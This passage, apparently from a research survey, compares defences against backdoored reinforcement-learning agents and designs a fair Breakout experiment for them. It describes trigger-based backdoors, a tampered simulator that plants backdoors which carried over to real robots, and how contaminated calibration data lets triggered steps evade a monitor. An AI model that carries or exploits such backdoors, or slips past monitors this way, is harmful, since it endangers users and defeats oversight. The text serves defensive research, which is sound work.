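The planner needs much more than the monitors do. Its simulator must also return rewards, but a user who downloads an agent may not know what reward it was trained on, and a wrong guess would make the planner optimise for the wrong goal.

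| Method | Clean runs | Rewards | Simulator with resets | Access to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BehaviorGuard | 1,000 episodes of up to 2,000 steps | Not needed | Not needed | Action probabilities |
| PolicyGuard | 20,000 episodes of up to 200 steps | Final reward of each clean episode | Not needed | Actions |
| Neuron monitor (Vyas and colleagues) | 10,000 episodes | Not needed | Not needed | Network internals |
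| Trained classifier (Acharya and colleagues) | Clean observations, plus labelled agents | Not needed for screening | Not needed | Network internals |
| Plan2Cleanse | None listed | At every simulated step | Needed | Actions |

Despite the label "Not Required", Plan2Cleanse needs a simulator, a reward function and, in Atari, data from an attack in the form of frames that show the trigger.

Chen and colleagues reply that simulators are already part of safety testing in fields such as robotics, and companies increasingly keep detailed simulated copies of their systems. Such a company already has most of what the planner needs. A small firm that has only downloaded an agent would have to build the simulator first.

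### Why resets are a powerful kind of access

In reinforcement learning theory, a learner with episodic access starts in whatever state the environment gives it and cannot undo its actions. A learner with a generative model can choose any state and action and sample the outcome. The planner needs something in between, because it has to return to states the game has already reached, especially the current one.

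Suppose a Breakout game is at step 400 and the planner wants 30 rollouts of 20 steps. This takes 600 steps if the planner can reset the game to step 400 before each rollout. Otherwise, it would have to start a new game for each rollout and repeat the first 400 moves, which would take 12,600 steps in total. Repeating the moves works only if they always have the same result. If each step had a 1% chance of turning out differently, only about 1.8% of the repeated games would follow the original as far as step 400.

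Resets make an even bigger difference for rare situations. If reaching some state takes 20 independent coin flips that all come up heads, a learner with episodic access will see it about once in a million episodes, while a learner with a generative model can start there immediately. A defender can't ignore such a state, even though it hardly affects the average score, because an attacker may be able to bring it about deliberately.

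A reset has to restore everything that affects what happens next. For a robot, that includes joint speeds and points of contact as well as position. It may also include the agent's memory. The agents that Wang and colleagues backdoored keep failing after the trigger ends, which requires the network to keep the trigger in memory. If the planner restores that memory, the agent will tend to fail in the rollouts too. Wiping it may make the agent play normally in the rollouts but not in the real contest.

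### If the simulator is wrong

Chen and colleagues argue that their planner can tolerate moderate errors in the simulator because its rollouts are short and it only has to rank moves, not predict their exact returns. Both points have some force. Suppose each simulated step has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ of departing from what would really happen, and each reward is between 0 and 1. By the time of the $j$th reward, the simulation has gone wrong with a probability of at most $(j-1)\varepsilon$. Over $H$ steps, the error in the expected return is therefore at most

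$$\sum_{j=1}^{H}(j-1)\,\varepsilon = \frac{H(H-1)}{2}\,\varepsilon .$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the worst-case error is 0.1 for a five-step rollout, about the length used for the robots, and 1.9 for the 20-step rollouts used in Atari. Shorter rollouts therefore limit the error, but in Breakout the worst case is still larger than the one point a brick in the lowest rows is worth.

Ranking also helps when the simulator's errors are the same for every move. If the simulated floor is slightly too slippery, all the candidates may look worse by a similar amount, and the best one still ranks first. But errors often differ between moves, and picking the highest return out of many favours moves whose returns the simulator overestimates. If 500 moves were equally good and their errors were independent and normally distributed, the top-ranked move's return would be overestimated by about three standard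 deviations.

The paper tests two kinds of imperfect reward in the ant and humanoid contests, but it doesn't test wrong dynamics. The first adds random noise to the reward at every step. The trigger search remained about as successful, and there were no false positives in 100,000 evaluation episodes. The second gives the agent +1 for winning, −1 for losing and nothing in between, and the search still succeeded on nearly every seed.

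Both tests covered the search for triggers but not the planner that replaces actions. If rewards came only at the end of a race, a five-step rollout would return zero for every move until the race's last few steps, so the planner could not rank the moves. The planner could be tested directly by planning in one simulator and racing in another with, say, 10% more friction or a heavier robot.

### If the simulator is hostile

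A simulator can also be deliberately inaccurate. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who releases a simulator with subtly altered dynamics, so that agents trained in it learn their task but also acquire a backdoor. Unlike in earlier attacks, the developer doesn't need to change or even see the agent's rewards.

In three simulated robot tasks, the resulting agents took the attacker's chosen action, or one close to it, more than 92% of the time when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, they performed about as well as agents trained in a simulator that had not been tampered with. The backdoors also worked on two physical robots, one of which accelerated into a collision. Rathbun and colleagues believe this is the first time a backdoor of this kind has carried over from a simulator to real machines.

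They studied training, but a planner relies on its simulator at least as much. If the simulator gives wrong results for a few moves, the planner can choose a harmful action even if nobody has changed the agent's weights. The danger is greatest when the agent and the simulator come from the same supplier, because the defender is then using one untrusted product to check another.

Monitors have this problem too if they are calibrated in the same environment. Rathbun and colleagues point out that clean data is unobtainable when the environment is hostile. Suppose 10% of BehaviorGuard's calibration steps contained the trigger and had the highest drift scores. The 95th-percentile threshold would then fall in the middle of the triggered scores, and about half of triggered steps would count as normal. The monitor needs five abnormal steps in a row, and if steps were independent, five triggered steps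 would all count as abnormal only about 3% of the time.

As an immediate precaution, Rathbun and colleagues recommend simulators whose code the user can inspect, whether open-source or built in-house, though they warn that inspection can miss things. A defender with recordings from the real system can also load recorded states into the simulator and check whether it predicts what happened next. This should reveal ordinary inaccuracies, but not an alteration that only takes effect in situations absent from the recordings.

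## Setting up and reporting a fair comparison: a worked design in Breakout

Breakout is convenient for comparing fine-tuning with planning because one emulator can serve both. Researchers can restore the emulator to any saved state, as the planner requires, and keep triggers out of it, which gives BIRD and Provable Defense a clean environment. Where possible, the design below uses the settings Chen and colleagues chose for Plan2Cleanse, so that readers can compare its results with the published ones.

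### Fix the deployment before the budget

The planner's total depends on how long the agent plays and how often the trigger appears. Researchers who chose the length after seeing the scores could make the planner look as cheap or as expensive as they liked. They should write down these settings before running anything:

| Setting | Choice |
|---|---|
| Attack | SleeperNets, with a 3×3 patch in a fixed place |
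| Agents for the results | 20 backdoored agents from different random seeds, each with a benign twin |
| Agents for tuning | 5 more backdoored agents, which never appear in the results |
| Poisoning rate | 0.2, or 110 of 550 steps |
| Episode | At most 550 decisions, with a frame skip of four |
| Deployment | 10 episodes, or 5,500 decisions, about 1,100 of them triggered |
| Evaluation | 10 deployments per agent with the trigger and 10 without |

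A benign twin starts from the same random seed as its backdoored partner and gets the same training without the poisoned frames. Researchers should draw the list of triggered steps in advance and use it for every defence. If they instead decided at random at each step whether to show the trigger, the number of triggered decisions in a deployment would have a standard deviation of about 30, which would add noise to both the scores and the costs.

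With a frame skip of four, ten episodes amount to about six minutes of play at the console's normal speed. Most real deployments would be much longer.

The emulator also needs some randomness. By default, the same moves always lead to the same game, and Machado and colleagues showed that an algorithm can exploit this. The Brute, which remembers good sequences of moves and repeats them, scored 1,432 in Space Invaders, while a standard learning agent scored 673. The researchers then introduced sticky actions, which give the emulator a 25% chance at each frame of repeating the previous move instead of executing the new one. The Brute's score fell to 148, while the learning agent's barely changed, rising to 687.

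The planner doesn't memorise games, but it also benefits from an emulator that behaves exactly as simulated. Sticky actions would remove that benefit with little disruption to ordinary play, since a new move would start only a third of a frame late on average. Resetting the emulator must not restore its random number generator, or the planner could predict which moves will stick. However, Machado and colleagues saw lower scores in Breakout with sticky actions, so researchers should repeat a few runs without them to compare with the published results.

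The same paper recommends ending an episode only when the game is over. A 550-step cap departs from this recommendation, but it limits the number of simulator steps the planner uses per episode. Fine-tuned agents need no simulator steps to keep playing, so researchers can let their games continue and record the score both at step 550 and at the end.

### Eight arms

Each arm of the experiment needs games with the trigger and games without it.

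| Arm | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Undefended backdoored agent | How much harm does the trigger do? |
| Benign twin | What score would a full repair reach, and does the patch distract a healthy agent? |
| Benign twin with the planner | How much does planning add to ordinary skill? |
| Plain fine-tuning | How much comes from extra practice alone? |
| BIRD | Does recovering the trigger before fine-tuning help? |
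| Provable Defense | Is filtering enough? |
| Planner | Does replanning restore the score, and at what cost? |
| Planner given the trigger's true location | How much of the remaining loss comes from poor detection? |

Plain fine-tuning is worth including, even though it left almost all of the trigger's damage in place when Chen, Guo and colleagues tried it in Breakout. It raised the agents' clean score from 298 to 317, nearly as much as BIRD, which raised it to 320. BIRD's gain in ordinary play may therefore come from practice, or from chance, since the scores had standard deviations of 35 to 39. Giving plain fine-tuning the same number of steps as BIRD would help to distinguish these explanations.

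SHINE could become a ninth arm once someone reproduces its original Pong result. It would need recordings of triggered games before deployment starts, and its score should include the points lost in those games.

### Matching the budgets in both directions

BIRD had 50,000 steps in the Plan2Cleanse comparison. Researchers can match the budgets by cutting the planner's to that number or by raising BIRD's to the planner's.

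A budget of 50,000 steps for the whole deployment gives the planner about 45 steps for each of its 1,100 triggered decisions, enough for two 20-step rollouts. The first rollout always follows the agent's own choices, so the planner would compare the suspect move with just one alternative, and the random noise might not even produce a different move. The planner could run full 600-step searches instead, but it would use up its budget after about 80 of them, before the end of the first episode, leaving the agent unprotected in the other nine. Researchers should use the tuning agents to choose between these allocations and then keep to their choice.

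The reverse comparison gives BIRD, plain fine-tuning and Provable Defense the 660,000 steps each that the planner would normally use. BIRD would then have 13 times its earlier budget, but only a third of the 2 million steps that Yu and colleagues allowed it in their timing test. The planner's 660,000 steps amount to about 12 hours of simulated Breakout to protect six minutes of play.

The smaller budget suits a defender who is limited to 50,000 steps and wants the best score within that limit. The larger one tests whether any lead the planner has comes from planning or from using more steps. In the published results with the trigger, the planner leads BIRD by 0.60 points. If BIRD's score stopped rising at 100,000 steps, a bigger budget would not have closed that gap. If BIRD overtook the planner at 300,000, the published lead would mostly reflect the methods' different step budgets.

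Both results would apply only to deployments of ten episodes. The next table shows how many simulator steps the planner uses for different deployment lengths and rollouts per decision.

| Episodes | Triggered decisions | 2 rollouts | 10 rollouts | 30 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 4,400 | 22,000 | 66,000 |
| 10 | 1,100 | 44,000 | 220,000 | 660,000 |
| 100 | 11,000 | 440,000 | 2.2 million | 6.6 million |

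A graph of average return against total steps would be more useful than either match alone, with one curve for each defence that works in advance and one planner curve for each deployment length. The planner's average score with ten rollouts is the same whether the agent plays one episode or a hundred, so the same games can be used for all the planner's curves and the extra work is small. Making the deployment ten times longer moves the planner's curve a factor of ten to the right but doesn't move BIRD's. The two defences give the same return for the same number of steps where their curves cross. The break-even formula can't be used to find this point because it leaves out the score.

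To draw BIRD's curve, researchers need its score after, say, 10,000, 50,000, 200,000 and 660,000 steps. Machado and colleagues similarly reported scores for ordinary training after 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames, so that later researchers could compare at any of those points. They also warn that the best score reached during training is biased upwards. Anyone who picks the best of several saved versions of an agent should therefore test that version again in new games.

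These budgets should be measured in steps, not episodes. Better players survive longer in many games, so a fixed number of training episodes gives more data to the methods that learn fastest. For the planner, longer survival means more triggered decisions, which increases the number of steps it uses. That number has to be counted from a log of the games.

### What goes into the count

The count should cover every step that a defender would have to repeat for a new agent, including searching for the trigger, calibrating a filter or monitor, and doing any reference runs used to set a threshold. It should also cover failed attempts, so if BIRD's first search returns a useless patch and the defender tries again with another seed, both searches count.

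The steps used for tuning are easy to overlook. A defender who uses BIRD has to choose how many neurons to reset for each agent. Trying five values for 5,000 steps each would take 25,000 steps, half of BIRD's budget here. With Provable Defense, the defender has to choose how many directions to keep. Testing ten values in ten capped games each would take up to 55,000 steps, more than four times the 12,000 clean steps it had in Plan2Cleanse.

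If researchers choose a setting once and use it for every agent, they should separately report the steps used to choose it, because later defenders can reuse the setting without repeating those steps. The researchers should choose it on the tuning agents only. Guo and Huang similarly tested their monitor on agents they had not used to fit it. Tuning on the test agents with the trigger present would give an unrealistic result even if the researchers counted every step, since a real defender doesn't have the trigger.

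Games played only to measure the final score don't count, and neither do the 5,500 steps of the deployment itself. On the settings above, the totals before any tuning would look like this:

| Defence | Environment steps | Simulator steps | Policy queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 50,000 | 0 | At least 50,000 |
| BIRD | 50,000 | 0 | At least 50,000 |
| Provable Defense | 12,000 | 0 | 12,000 |
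| Planner | 1,000 | 660,000 | 710,000 |

The planner uses its 1,000 environment steps to locate the patch, making 50 policy queries per step. Its other 660,000 queries come from the rollouts. In every column, one step means one decision, or four frames.

A few lines of code around the emulator and the policy can collect these numbers by counting every call. The counts would include searches started by false alarms and exclude those that never ran because the planner's check missed the trigger, so they would be more accurate than an estimate based on 1,100 triggered decisions.

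### Are simulator steps too cheap to count?

A defender of the planner could object that simulator steps cost almost nothing, so it makes no sense to add them to steps in a real environment. This is a good reason to keep the columns separate, and then anyone can apply their own prices. Let $p_e$, $p_s$ and $p_q$ be the prices of an environment step, a simulator step and a policy query. On the totals above, the planner costs less than BIRD if

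$$49{,}000\,p_e > 660{,}000\,(p_s + p_q), \quad\text{or}\quad p_e > 13.5\,(p_s + p_q).$$

An environment step must therefore use at least 13.5 times the resources of a simulator step and its query combined. For a deployment of 100 episodes, the ratio rises to 135. This calculation leaves out BIRD's gradient updates, and counting them would favour the planner somewhat.

Suppose the same totals applied to a robot that makes 20 decisions per second, and that policy queries took no time. BIRD's 50,000 steps would take about 42 minutes on the robot. A simulator running at 1,900 steps per second, roughly the speed of the phone-network simulator in Plan2Cleanse, would finish the planner's 660,000 steps in 6 minutes. The planner would be much faster for ten episodes, but for a hundred it would take 58 minutes, while BIRD would still take 42.

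The objection also assumes that BIRD has to train on the robot. A defender who has the planner's simulator could run BIRD in it too, so both methods would use simulated interactions, which are easier to collect than real ones. The planner might still need a less accurate simulator, because it starts each search from the robot's real state and looks only a few steps ahead, whereas retraining in a poor simulator could damage the agent's behaviour everywhere. That is plausible, but it depends on the simulator's quality, so researchers should test it by giving both methods the same imperfect simulator.

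Policy queries can also cost more than the simulation. If the emulator were free and each query to a large model cost a hundredth of a cent, the planner's 710,000 queries would cost $71.

Prices don't capture deadlines, so the results also need the average and longest times per decision on stated hardware.

### Clean data as a dose

Researchers can vary the amount of clean data and plot the score at each amount, instead of marking clean data as "Required" or "Not Required". Testing with 0, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 clean steps would cover most of the range in the published experiments.

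| Clean steps | Full capped episodes | Most directions Provable Defense can keep | Triggered steps at 1% contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 18 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 182 | 28,224 | 1,000 |

With no clean steps, plain fine-tuning, BIRD and Provable Defense can't run, so they get the undefended agent's score. The planner's curve is flat because it uses no clean recordings. But the graph needs a note that anyone who can run the planner can also collect clean steps in its simulator. The left-hand end of the other curves therefore applies to a defender who couldn't run the planner either.

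The number of directions that Provable Defense keeps needs to be retuned for each dose of clean data. If there is time to test a second trigger, the missing brick that Vyas and colleagues used would be a good choice, because its dose curve should show whether extra clean data helps at all.

Researchers should keep reducing the dose until the defence fails. In the phone-network tests by Uddin and colleagues, the filter still worked at the smallest dose tried, so the results don't show the minimum dose a defender needs.

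Each dose should also be tested in a contaminated version, because a defender can't be certain that an environment is clean. A reasonable start would be to show the trigger on 1% of the supposedly clean steps, and then on a much smaller share of them for Provable Defense. Suppose the patch changes nine pixels by 1, on a scale from 0 to 1, in a direction in which clean frames never vary. A single triggered frame among 100,000 would give that direction a variance of about $9/100{,}000$, or 0.00009. That is far above the cut-off of $10^{-10}$ that Bharti and colleagues used, so the filter would let the trigger through.

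Contamination could lead BIRD to preserve the backdoor, but the real reward would also penalise bad moves on the triggered steps, so the net effect is hard to predict.

For a fair test, the planner's simulator should have the same contamination. With the trigger on 1% of simulated steps, about 18% of 20-step rollouts would contain it at least once. The agent would misbehave in some of these rollouts, and the planner might reject a good opening move because of a bad one later.

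### Twenty agents rather than one

The sample size that matters most is the number of independently trained agents. Training is partly random, so another agent with the same kind of backdoor may be easier or harder to repair. Researchers who play 2,000 games with one backdoored agent learn a lot about that agent but little about the defence. Chen, Guo and colleagues used five agents for each of BIRD's scenarios, and Yuan and colleagues repeated each SHINE experiment with three random seeds. Plan2Cleanse doesn't give the number of Atari agents.

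Suppose the experiment has $A$ agents and plays $G$ games with each. The standard error of the planner's average lead over BIRD is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_A^2}{A} + \frac{\sigma_G^2}{A\,G}} ,$$

where $\sigma_A$ measures how much the true lead varies between agents, and $\sigma_G$ how much the observed lead varies between games with the same agent. Nobody has published these values for Breakout, but 1.5 and 5 points would be plausible. With them, 2,000 games with a single agent give a standard error of 1.5 points. The same 2,000 games spread over 20 agents give 0.35.

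The 95% confidence interval for 20 agents would then extend about 0.74 points either side of the average, compared with 2.0 for five agents. The planner's published lead of 0.60 over BIRD is smaller than both, and distinguishing a lead of that size from zero would take about 30 agents. Researchers can estimate $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_G$ from the five tuning agents and adjust the number of agents before the main experiment.

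These figures depend on testing every defence on the same agents and analysing the difference between the defences' scores for each agent. Some agents play better than others whatever the defence, and taking differences cancels out this variation. If the scores under each defence had a standard deviation of 3 points between agents and a correlation of 0.875, the differences would have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Testing each defence on a separate group of agents would require eight times as many agents per defence for the same precision.

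General advice on reinforcement learning experiments gives similar numbers. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then drew smaller samples from the results. These samples often gave misleading rankings, and a reliable median needed 50 to 100 runs. Each run's score was an average over 100 plays of the game, as in the design here.

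They recommend reporting a bootstrap confidence interval instead of an average alone. The bootstrap repeatedly resamples the results to see how much the average moves. Here it has to resample whole agents, because games with the same agent aren't independent. The method is unreliable with very few agents. Agarwal and colleagues found that the intervals were too narrow with three runs. In one example from *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a guide to running such experiments, four kinds of interval missed the true average when calculated from ten runs. In that example, about 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals, and 30 for a good estimate of the average.

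To summarise results over many games, Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averages the rest. This doesn't suit backdoor defences, because it can drop the agents on which a defence fails, and those matter most to a defender. Suppose a defence brings 16 of the 20 agents up to 21 points but fails on the other four, which score 8. The ordinary mean is 18.4, but the interquartile mean is 21 because it leaves out all four failures.

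The performance profile, another of their tools, works much better here. It plots the share of runs that score above each threshold, and in this example it would show that only 80% of the agents score more than 15. With 20 agents, a paper can also print every score.

Agarwal and colleagues advise against classifying results as significant or not significant, since a test can find a trivial difference significant if the sample is large and miss a real difference if it is small. The papers on BIRD and SHINE both report p-values from paired tests. SHINE's table lists most of them as ">0.001", presumably a misprint for "<0.001", because a p-value above 0.001 could be anything up to 1. An interval for the difference in points would have been more informative and easier to check.

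Training would take more computation than any other part of the design. If each of the 45 agents took 80 million states, as in Kiourti and colleagues' attack, the total would be 3.6 billion. The three arms with a planner would take about 400 million simulator steps at 30 rollouts per decision, or 11% of the training total. If the researchers published their agents, other teams could skip the training and test every new defence against the same backdoors.

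### A one-page reporting table

The table below lists the information needed to check whether two budgets match. The entries describe each paper's own experiments, and are specific to Breakout where the paper reports games separately. For BIRD, "not in main text" means the supplement may still give the number.

| Item | BIRD | SHINE | Provable Defense | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack; share of steps with trigger | TrojDRL, untargeted; all | TrojDRL, targeted; not reported | White square patch | SleeperNets, 3×3 patch; 20% |
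| Episode limit; frame skip | Not in main text | 2,000 steps; not reported | Natural end of game | 550 steps; not reported |
| Agents; games | 5 agents; 1,000 games | 3 seeds; 1,000 games | 20 games per point | Not reported |
| Clean data | Clean environment; steps not in main text | None | Up to 36,864 states, one per episode | None listed |
| Triggered data | None | 1,000 recorded games, 100 of them failures | None | Needed to locate the patch; amount not reported for main test |
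| Environment steps for retraining | Not in main text | Not reported | No retraining | No retraining |
| Simulator steps | None | None | None | 600 or 1,000 per replanned decision; total not reported |
| Policy queries | Not in main text | Not reported | One per decision, plus calibration | 50 per screened frame; total not reported |
| Tuning | 10 to 30 neurons, chosen per agent; steps not in main text | Fixed main settings; search cost not reported | Number of directions kept | Settings differ by game; search cost not reported |
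| Computing time | Hours not in main text | 17 hours | 56 minutes of preparation, as timed by Yu and colleagues | Not reported for Atari |
| Score without trigger, before and after | 298; 320 | 22.33; 25.35 | Graph only | 22.93; 22.93 |
| Score with trigger, before and after | 8.0; 269 | 16.40; 28.63 | Graph only | 16.25; 20.50 |
| Effect on benign agents | F1 over ten agents, five of them benign | Clean score 27.50 before, 26.27 after | Does not classify agents | No triggers found; number of agents not reported |
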